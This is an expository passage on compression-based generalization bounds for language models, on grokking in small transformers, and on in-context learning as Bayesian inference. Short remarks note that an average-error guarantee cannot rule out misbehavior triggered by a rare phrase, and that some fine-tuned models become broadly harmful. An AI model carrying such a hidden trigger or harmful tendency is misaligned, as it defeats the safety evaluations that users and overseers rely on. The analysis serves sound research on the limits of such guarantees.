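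$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{d}}{2n}},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training has moved from the prior. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model and the prior gives that model a probability of at least $2^{-L}$, the divergence is at most $L\ln2$, which gives almost the same formula as before. A wider spread can be cheaper, because weights that can vary without harming the predictions need less precise descriptions. But the guarantee then applies to a system that draws its model at random, while companies deploy a single fixed model. The bounds published for language models below all use a single model too.

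### Shrinking the model first

Since the gap depends on bits per sample, researchers compress a model before applying the bound. The guarantee then covers the compressed model, which may predict worse than the original. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models using this method.

They counted whole documents as the independent samples because the tokens within a document depend on one another. This is an idealization, since web pages often contain text copied from one another, and it makes $n$ much smaller than the number of tokens.

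Log loss caused another difficulty because it has no upper limit. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of zero, its loss is infinite. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed the model's predictions with a small amount $\alpha$ of uniform guessing, which gives all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. No token's loss can then exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, mixing in 1 percent limits the loss to about 22 bits and adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. The drawback is that the square root in the Occam bound must be multiplied by the width of the loss's range, which is about 22 instead of 1.

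SubLoRA shortens a trained model's description by learning only a short list of numbers. Training starts from random weights, and a fixed random projection expands the list into changes to the large weight matrices. A random seed reproduces both the starting weights and the projection, so the description needs little beyond the list.

For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, this guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. Without SubLoRA, the bound was 70.76, which is worse than uniform guessing. But the model without SubLoRA was far better in practice. Its measured loss on unseen documents was 4.35 bits per token, while the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 and often wrote ungrammatical text.

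Lotfi and colleagues also obtained bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 for four larger versions, with up to 849 million weights, and concluded that larger models find more compressible solutions. They had tuned the method only on the smallest model, which may have made the bounds for the larger ones worse. Still, the bounds differ by less than 0.2 bits, so they only modestly support a general claim about scale.

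### Counting tokens instead of documents

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound that counted tokens as samples could allow a much longer description. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent.

At each position in the text, the model's loss on the token that actually came next may differ from its average loss over all possible next tokens, weighted by the source's true probabilities. The difference can be positive or negative, but its expected value is zero given everything earlier in the text. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total is likely to drift, as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent samples.

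This let them use ordinary trained models, compressed only by storing each weight in fewer bits. The table gives the guaranteed losses from both papers in bits per token.

| Model | Sample | Guaranteed loss | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, SubLoRA | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 849 million weights, SubLoRA | document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
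| GPT-2, 774 million weights | token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The Llama 2 figures use two bits per weight and a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens called Amber. The largest model predicts the text better than the smallest but has the weakest guarantee, because its description is ten times as long. The effect can be checked with the Occam formula on a simpler loss, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is wrong. The formula allows a gap between the error rate on the collection and the error rate on new text of about 6 percentage points for the model with 7 billion weights and about 20 for the one with 70 billion. The published guarantees are error rates of at most 47.5 percent for the smaller model and 58.3 percent for the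 larger.

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether such bounds reflect only word frequencies and common word pairs by computing the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which are tables that predict each token from the last few. The best table used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with about 7.6 for GPT-2. Tables with longer contexts did worse because they had to store many more numbers.

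They also trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, and then stored the weights at lower and lower precision. The models lost the ability to recall the random sequences far sooner than the formula-based ones. This fits the idea behind the bound, that memorized details need many bits and regular patterns need few.

The token-level guarantee is narrower than the document-level one. It covers only contexts that occurred in the data, with the next token drawn afresh. If the data contain the start of a sentence about a court case, the bound covers other ways that sentence could have continued, but not a new sentence about another case. Lotfi and colleagues argue that many different tokens could follow many of these contexts, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one that occurred. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models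 of several sizes and found that it correlated at 97.9 percent with accuracy on other tasks. But nearly everything about these models improves with size, so a high correlation across sizes is weak evidence. The restriction to contexts in the data matters less in antibody design, another of their applications, because biologists start from known sequences and modify them.

### Does the guarantee improve with scale?

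To get the lowest loss for a given amount of computing, developers increase weights and training tokens together, at about 20 tokens per weight. Because this ratio stays constant as models grow, the Occam bound alone gives no reason for the gap to shrink. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues looked for such a reason in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025).

They replaced Azuma's inequality, which allows for the loss jumping across its whole range at every token, with one that uses how much the loss actually varies. Let $C$ be the length of the model's description per training token, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Their bound on the gap is

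$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\text{rounding loss},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss, $\sqrt{2C}$ is the cost of mixing in uniform guesses, and the rounding loss comes from storing the weights in fewer bits. In a typical case, with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, $C$ is roughly 1/9. The terms are then about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token. The older formula would give at least 2.6 for the main term alone. A gap of 1.8 nats is still large next to a training loss of around 2, but uniform guessing has a loss of about 11.

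Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. The guaranteed loss fell along with the training loss as the models grew. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding its weights to four bits each degraded it too much. At a fixed number of bits per weight, the two largest terms in the gap do not shrink as models grow, so most of the improvement in the guaranteed loss must come from lower training loss.

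Their stronger argument for scale uses the prequential code to estimate the information in each model from the area between its loss curve and the curve's final level. They found that this information grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training data. At that rate, four times as much data puts only twice as much information into the model, so the description length per token halves. For the Pythia models, this estimate still gives looser bounds than counting bits per weight. If the trends continue, it would give tighter bounds once models reach somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights.

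"Provably" is a little strong for this part of the argument. The estimate assumes that the final model's code for the data is close to the shortest one, which Finzi and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly guaranteed. The extrapolation assumes that loss keeps following its present scaling law. Finzi and colleagues also say that the argument doesn't explain why trained models contain so little information.

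### Counting only the update

Fine-tuning changes an existing model using a much smaller dataset. If the developers made the original model without using that dataset, the original model can be part of the decoder, and only the change counts toward $L$. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied this to judges, which are language models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tuned five judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four sets of labeled examples.

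Even a small update can take too many bits to give a non-vacuous bound. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune with limited resources, learns low-rank changes to the weight matrices. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labeled responses, these changes took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or at least 2.7 bits per sample. Every LoRA bound was vacuous on all four datasets. Lamb and colleagues then used a far more restricted update, which learns as few as one number for each layer of the network. For the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3, these numbers took 64 bits at the smallest setting. Storing a separate scale for each layer would have added 512 bits, so they used a single 16-bit scale for the whole network.

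These tiny updates gave guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, that error rates on BeaverTails were at most 16.9 to 22.6 percent. The measured error rates on test data were only slightly lower, at 16.2 to 21.3 percent. The LoRA judges made fewer errors, about 14 to 15 percent, but had no useful guarantee. On Egida, a set of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, with only 792 samples, the guaranteed maximums were 36 to 40 percent, roughly twice the measured error rates or more.

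Developers can get a similar guarantee much more simply by testing on fresh samples. Nobody used those samples to choose the model, so $L$ is zero. With 10,000 of them and $d=0.01$, the gap is about 0.015 for a model of any size. Lamb and colleagues found that holding back about a tenth of the data gave tighter guarantees than their own method on the two smallest datasets. Their method is better when labels are too scarce to hold any back. Otherwise, these bounds are mainly useful as explanations, because they connect a model's success on new data to the length of its description.

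### A fixed prior and an unchanged source

Leaving the original model out of the count is safe only if its developers did not train it on the samples used for the guarantee. Otherwise that model could have memorized the answers, and the short update would not include the memorized information. Lamb and colleagues are not aware of any such overlap, but they did not build the original models. The bounds for Llama 2 avoid the problem by counting all the weights. Choices made after seeing the data must also be counted, although they add little. Picking the best of a thousand settings adds 10 bits, while a prompt written to suit the samples adds its full code length.

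Every bound in this section requires new data to come from the same source as the old, which is a strict condition for a deployed system. For a judge, the source includes the model whose responses it checks, that model's instructions and sampling settings, and the mix of prompts users send. If any of these changes, the guarantee no longer holds until someone recomputes it on newly labeled samples. The Egida responses come from ten different models, so the guarantee applies to the mixture and not to each model separately. The guarantee still holds when some prompts are hostile, provided they are as common in use as in the samples. The theorem doesn't limit the loss on inputs from other sources, which a later section covers.

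A related problem arises when a language model generates text, because its own words become the context, and these contexts may not resemble those in the training data. Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of generated text may be more relevant than bounding log loss on natural text. They also note that nobody yet fully understands the step from single tokens to whole sequences.

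The bounds also do not show how close a model is to the best possible predictor, because they only compare its true loss with its training loss. Goldberg and colleagues conclude in their October 2026 survey that the known theorems for converting compressors into predictors do not yet give guarantees for concrete language models. These theorems measure success against the shortest description that a computer can decode in reasonable time, which nobody knows how to calculate for real text. In one of the most general results, halving the permitted error roughly squares the bound on running time. Goldberg and colleagues add that a compressor with a good overall compression rate can still give inaccurate probabilities for particular next tokens.

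### Average loss and particular behavior

All these bounds guarantee only an average. A judge with a guaranteed error rate of 17 percent has the same guarantee whether its errors are all missed harmful responses or all false alarms. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 had looser bounds than the originals, because training for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. These bounds don't directly measure whether the chat versions give better or safer answers.

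A guarantee about average error may not rule out rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves only after a phrase that appears in one document in a million, the misbehavior changes its average error rate per document by at most 0.000001. Even for a model fixed in advance and checked on 100 million documents, the Occam bound allows a gap between the measured and true error rates about 150 times that size, so the same guarantee would hold with or without the misbehavior.

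## Grokking: when a network moves from memorizing to a rule

The Occam bound's guarantee covers any network with a short description, but it gives no reason to expect that training will find one. A network that gets every training case right may have memorized the answers or learned a rule that produces them, and its training loss is close to zero either way. In a few small experiments, researchers have watched a network move from memorizing to using a rule. The sign of this change is grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen cases long after the network has fitted its training cases.

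### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where results wrap around so that only the numbers 0 to 96 occur. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the number 5 only from the equations that contained it. The network trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions.

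The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half of the equations, which it hadn't trained on, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, when 25 to 30 percent of the table was in the training set, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or less together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to the training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which some of the explanations below do not easily account for.

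### A circuit that adds by turning

What had such a network learned? Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, answered this for a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay on addition modulo 113. It saw 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. Here is the same procedure for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2:

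1. Turn each number into an angle. With seven numbers on the circle, neighbors are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The network's first layer stores each angle as a cosine and a sine: (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.
2. Add the angles by multiplying these values. The cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and a similar formula gives a sine of 0.97. That point is at 102.9 degrees, the position of the number 2.
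3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.
4. Repeat with a different spacing and add up the scores. With neighbors 102.9 degrees apart, 2 scores 1 again but 1 and 3 score −0.22. The total for 2 is now 2, and no other number gets more than 0.40.

One spacing would hardly be enough modulo 113, because some wrong answer would always score within 0.002 of the right one. The network used five spacings. Deleting any one of the five from its output greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent.

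Other networks learn other procedures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer trained on multiplication turns it into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed base and adding the exponents. Even for plain addition, different training settings can lead to different circuits, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

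Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they looked for it earlier in training. The network memorized its training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit grew steadily, though the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. That loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers. So the jump in accuracy came at the end of a long, gradual change that the usual measurements did not show.

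### When the rule is the shorter description

The minimum description length principle favors whichever takes fewer bits, the table or the rule. One answer modulo 113 takes $\log_2 113\approx 6.8$ bits, so a table of the 3,830 training sums takes about 26,000 bits, and it grows with every added sum. A rule takes the same number of bits however many sums it covers. If the rule took 10,000 bits, it would be shorter than the table for any training set of more than about 1,470 sums. A rule of 100,000 bits would never be shorter, because even the complete table takes only 87,000 bits.

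Nanda and colleagues offered a version of this argument as speculation. It can be used to work out which description is shorter, but not whether training will reach it. On one of Power and colleagues' tasks, $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized within the allotted steps, even though the formula is short and the network had 95 percent of the table to learn from. An ordinary training program doesn't measure description length, so something else has to push the network toward the short description.

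In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed that weight decay causes the shift from memorizing to a rule. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits make the network more confident and so reduce the log loss further. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. On their account, the network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is quicker to learn, but the circuit for the rule is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens it at the expense of the memorizing one.

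They checked the premise on networks that could only memorize because their training labels were random. The more cases these networks had to store, the larger the weights they needed to produce logits of a given size. Networks that had learned the rule did not need larger weights when trained on more data.

If this is right, there is a critical amount of data below which memorizing is more efficient, and a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on less data than that. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they named ungrokking, and then observed it. They trained networks on the full addition table until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to nearly zero. As they had also predicted, the critical size was the same for different strengths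 of weight decay. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks lost the rule while training only on sums they had already seen, all of which agreed with it.

They also trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up generalizing only partially, one of them with 83 percent accuracy on unseen sums.

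Ungrokking is the best evidence for this kind of account, since few theories of grokking have predicted such an odd result in advance. However, Varma and colleagues measured efficiency by the size of the weights, not in bits, and small weights can still store a lot of detail in their later digits.

### Does the description get shorter?

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tried to measure directly how many bits it takes to describe a network. Running an ordinary compressor on the raw weights reveals almost nothing about this, because the weights are full of random digits left over from the start of training. So they rounded each network's weights, replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations, and kept the version that compressed to the smallest file while changing the training loss by less than 1. On addition, subtraction, multiplication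 and division modulo 113, the file size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. Networks trained without weight decay or similar regularization never generalized, and their file size stayed high.

DeMoss and colleagues could not see the pattern in some of the networks trained with plain weight decay when they only rounded the weights. Their main result comes from networks trained with an extra penalty on effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. Their compression method also exploits low rank, so the penalty itself may have caused part of the fall in compressed size. The compressed files were still too large for the Occam bound to guarantee anything. With the 2,554 sums they used for addition, a network would have to fit into about 920 bytes for the bound to give any guarantee.

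Another measure is the local learning coefficient, which reflects how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that there is a two-part code whose excess length on large datasets depends on this coefficient, so there is good reason to treat it as a measure of description length. There is less evidence from grokking. One reader of a hackathon project, *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, pointed out that the coefficient kept rising around the time the network began to generalize, perhaps because the training loss was falling.

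A fall in complexity that accompanies generalization might also be a result of it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tested this on 29 small transformers that learned modular addition. All of them memorized their training sums within 250 steps, and they reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen sums between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The effective rank of one of the main weight matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95 percent, whether it got there early or late. Capping the rank of that matrix from the start left the timing unchanged or delayed it, and capping the rank of the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from generalizing. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause.

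That conclusion is about rank, which is only one ingredient of description length. When Mehendale and Chopra instead counted the directions needed to keep a transformer's outputs nearly unchanged, the count fell from at least 27 per matrix to between 8 and 13 as accuracy rose. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) measures the network's internal representations instead of its weights and reports that they collapse before the network generalizes. But a simpler network in Mehendale and Chopra's study learned addition perfectly and still needed at least 122 of its 128 directions. Complexity seems to rise and then fall in small transformers under weight decay or similar pressure, but nobody has shown that the fall makes them generalize.

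### Explanations without compression

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without mentioning description length. A network can start out "lazy", meaning its weights change so little that it keeps its initial random features and only learns how to combine them. That can be enough to fit the training cases but not unseen ones. If the network later starts to change its features, it can learn ones that suit the task, so its accuracy on unseen cases rises late.

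Their main evidence is a small network that groks under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, while its weights grow. They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which makes the network more or less lazy. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, this adjustment alone could eliminate grokking.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced part of the puzzle to a more mundane cause, rounding error. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, adds up exponentials of the logits. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once the right answer's logit is about 16 ahead of the others, the computer rounds the loss to zero, and the training signal for the right answer disappears. Networks reach this state because, once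 they fit the training cases, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to scale up all the logits, which doesn't change any answer.

When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had only memorized began to generalize without weight decay, and their weights again grew. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the logits eliminated the delay before generalization. These results probably explain why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure. Their networks may have stopped learning before they could find the rule.

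Weight decay is not necessary for grokking, although it often makes a large difference. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), 20 percent of training runs of a 12,000-weight network grokked with no weight decay, 90 percent with a decay of 0.1, and none with a decay of 1. Varma and colleagues call their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent has a built-in bias with a similar effect.

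These accounts mostly address different questions, so they compete less than they seem to. Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues explain why the rule arrives late, or never. The compression account addresses why the network should learn a rule at all when a lookup table fits the training cases equally well. Feature learning could be the process by which a network reaches the shorter description, and rounding errors could be one thing that prevents it from getting there.

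The accounts conflict over what drives the change. If a network can generalize while its weights grow, then a preference for small weights can't be the general mechanism. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't require the rule to be shorter than the table, only that the network can learn features that fit the rule. It has more trouble explaining ungrokking, since it gives no obvious reason why a network that has already learned good features would lose them when some of the training cases are removed. Repeating the ungrokking experiment without weight decay would be a useful test. If the reversal still occurred, something besides weight decay would have to favor the more efficient solution.

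### Do large language models grok?

Grokking is most dramatic when a network trains on a small table thousands of times. *Omnigrok* (2022) also produced it with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual setup. In pretraining, a language model sees most of its text only about once, so it has little chance to memorize the text long before it generalizes. Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers given an endless supply of fresh examples still learned some skills abruptly. This was not grokking, because performance on seen and unseen cases improved together.

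Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They found no single moment at which the model generalized. They grouped training texts by when the loss on them settled at a low value, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Performance on the questions rose some time after the loss had settled, and the delay was longer for groups whose loss settled later. During this period, different texts began to take more similar routes through the model's specialized subnetworks, which Li and colleagues interpreted as a move toward shared methods.

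This is suggestive, but it stretches the definition. Li and colleagues call a text memorized when its loss is low and stable, and they acknowledge that this can happen before the model has seen the text, which other researchers might call generalization. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) objects that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. It tests grammar instead, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point.

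Other work supports the looser claim that language models acquire abilities in stages. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined checkpoints of OLMo-2, another open model. The version with 7 billion weights could copy a repeated label from the prompt at the first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens, but the ability to find a label by its category appeared later, by 630 billion. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes earlier research that divides pretraining into a warm-up, a phase in which the model's representations spread out, and a phase in which they compress. These phases resemble the rise and fall in small networks, but without a period of pure memorization. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), which argues for a compression theory of intelligence, sensibly treats grokking as an idealized illustration rather than core evidence.

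*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, warns that when an ability can appear after a little more training, tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model. This warning applies even if nothing in pretraining counts as grokking.

### A rule for one table

Grokking shows that a network trained only to predict answers can end up computing them by a rule that covers cases it never saw. In modular addition, researchers can read that rule from the weights. The network represents the numbers as points on a circle and adds them by adding their angles, which is strong evidence against the view that such networks can only store and retrieve their training cases.

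The unseen cases, however, were missing entries in an addition table. All 113 numbers that label its rows and columns appeared in training, and the network has no symbol for any other number. It gives 60 + 60 = 7, which is correct modulo 113, and nothing in its training would lead it to 120. So the experiments don't test what a learned rule does with inputs from outside the table.

These experiments don't test for goals either. Training scored each answer separately, and no answer affected the network's next input, so the network had no outcome to pursue. Researchers have since used circuit efficiency to explain why some fine-tuned models become broadly harmful, but that argument needs evidence from models whose behavior has consequences.

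## Learning from examples in the prompt

The grokking networks needed thousands of passes through a table to learn its rule. A language model can learn a rule from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish" after the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. The compression view helps explain this ability, called in-context learning, because a program that compresses varied text well has to learn from the text as it processes it.

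### Two coins and one bit

Suppose half of all documents record flips of a fair coin, the other half record flips of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and none are labeled. The best predictor starts with a weight of 1/2 on each coin, so it gives heads a probability of 70 percent for the first flip. After each flip, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each coin's weight by that coin's probability of producing the result and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

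Five heads in a row have a probability of about 0.03 with the fair coin and about 0.59 with the biased one. After seeing them, the predictor puts a weight of 0.59/(0.59 + 0.03), or about 95 percent, on the biased coin. Its forecast of another head is

$$0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.5\approx0.88.$$

The regret bound for mixtures implies that not knowing the coin in advance adds at most $\log_2 2=1$ bit per document. On the five heads, the mixture uses 1.69 bits, while a predictor that knew the coin was biased would use 0.76. A predictor that never adapts can do no better than forecast a 70 percent chance of heads every time, which adds about 147 bits on average for a document of 1,000 flips. Even with a thousand equally likely coins, the adaptive predictor would use at most 10 extra bits.

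Ordinary text also has hidden sources: its language, subject, format and speaker. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain why training on such text leads toward Bayes' rule. The predictor with the lowest average log loss over all documents is the mixture of all the sources, each weighted by how often it occurs. A network that reached this minimum would have to make the same forecasts as the mixture. Its weights no longer change after training, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, change as it reads. In early experiments that the paper reviews, networks trained on coin flips matched the exact Bayesian forecasts on new sequences, and their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails.

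The argument applies only to a network that can represent the mixture and has reached the minimum. Large language models probably meet neither condition exactly.

### From hidden tasks to code lengths

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this idea to prompts. They supposed that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, where a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the opening sentences. The examples in a prompt share a concept too, so the model's forecast is

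$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{concepts}}p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Each new example shifts weight toward the concepts that predicted it well, just as each head shifted weight toward the biased coin.

Prompts differ from ordinary documents because they place separate examples side by side, which creates unnatural transitions. In a biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist" but rarely by "Mahatma Gandhi", as it could be in a list of examples. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most likely answer still converges to the best one as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh these transitions. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining data perfectly and that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated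 those data.

Small networks trained on artificial documents with hidden concepts learned from examples in the prompt. Larger networks learned better from examples even when their pretraining loss was no lower. The theory doesn't explain this difference, which suggests that a model's average code length alone isn't enough to judge its ability to adapt.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connected in-context learning to compression more directly, through the prequential code. In their version, the model learns by reading examples instead of by training between batches. The examples in a prompt are the data, the language model with its fixed weights is the learning program, and the activations after each example are what that program has learned so far. The prequential code length of the examples is then the next-token loss summed over the prompt.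 Pretraining lowers the same sum across a huge variety of documents, so it is in effect a search for a learning program that gives short prequential codes. The Bayesian mixture is the program with the shortest codes on average, so this account and the Bayesian one describe the same minimum. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that theirs also covers learners that never reach that minimum.

They go further and argue that such a program fits *simple* models to its examples. This step is looser, because the sum is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description and leaves out the bits needed to describe the language model itself. Training on many different tasks makes it harder for the weights to store the answers to any one of them, but describing the weights still takes bits.

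Their experiments support the claim in small settings. They trained the same kind of transformer in two ways, either to predict the next example or to predict an example already in the prompt. A bottleneck in the network kept it from copying the answer. With few examples, the network trained on next examples made smaller errors on new cases, but the difference disappeared with many examples. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the network trained on past examples fitted needlessly complicated curves.

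Elmoznino and colleagues also used ordinary training to fit a small network from scratch to each set of examples. This did worse than in-context learning when there were few examples, but on a task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind it did better when there were many. A transformer reads its prompt in one pass with a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas ordinary training can continue for as long as it helps. Training for short codes therefore doesn't guarantee that a given architecture will find them.

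### Memorizing tasks or solving new ones

A predictor that recognizes tasks from its training may be useless on any other task. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight random inputs and one output, computed by multiplying each input by its hidden number, summing the results and adding some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict each output. Pretraining used a fixed set of tasks but new examples each time.

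Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two ideal predictors:

- The memorizing predictor considers only the tasks in the training set and weights them by Bayes' rule, like the predictor for the two coins. Nothing can beat it on the training tasks.
- Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, is the best possible predictor when each task is a new random list of eight numbers.

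With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it became more like ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, training longer on the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor, but above it, training longer made it better at new tasks. At 32,768 tasks, the transformer came close to ridge regression even though a standard training run included about 3,900 sequences from each task.

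The threshold also grew surprisingly slowly as the problem got harder. Going from 8 hidden numbers to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled it each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and making a small transformer larger raised it.

Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian because the transformer departs from the best predictor for its own training tasks. A simple compression account doesn't easily explain the behavior either, since the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. The behavior is easier to explain if the model counts as part of the description, because the memorizing predictor has to store eight numbers for every task, or about 262,000 numbers for 32,768 tasks, while ridge regression stores none.

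Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade between loss and complexity into a formula. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task of predicting the colors of balls drawn from urns. In each one they modeled the transformer's forecast as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor $M$ and a generalizing predictor $G$, with weights $w_M$ and $w_G$ given by

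$$\ln\frac{w_M}{w_G}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. The term $\Delta K$ penalizes the memorizing predictor's extra complexity, estimated by running ordinary compressors on the code and data for each predictor. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ and an exponent inside $\Delta K$ come from fitting the formula to the transformer's outputs.

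Early in training, $N$ is small, so the penalty dominates and the transformer generalizes. Later the loss term can overtake the penalty, and the transformer begins to memorize. This is the reverse of grokking, where memorization comes first. In grokking, the table and the rule can also fit the training cases equally well, while here the memorizing predictor is better on the training tasks.

Setting the formula to zero gives the amount of training at which memorization takes over:

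$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 1/2, doubling the penalty would quadruple $N^*$. Adding tasks increases the penalty, so the formula predicts a disproportionately later takeover, which the experiments largely confirmed. The formula also reproduced the transformers' outputs closely, with only three fitted constants for 11 training runs. On measures where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.97 for regression and for the urns, and 0.92 for classification.

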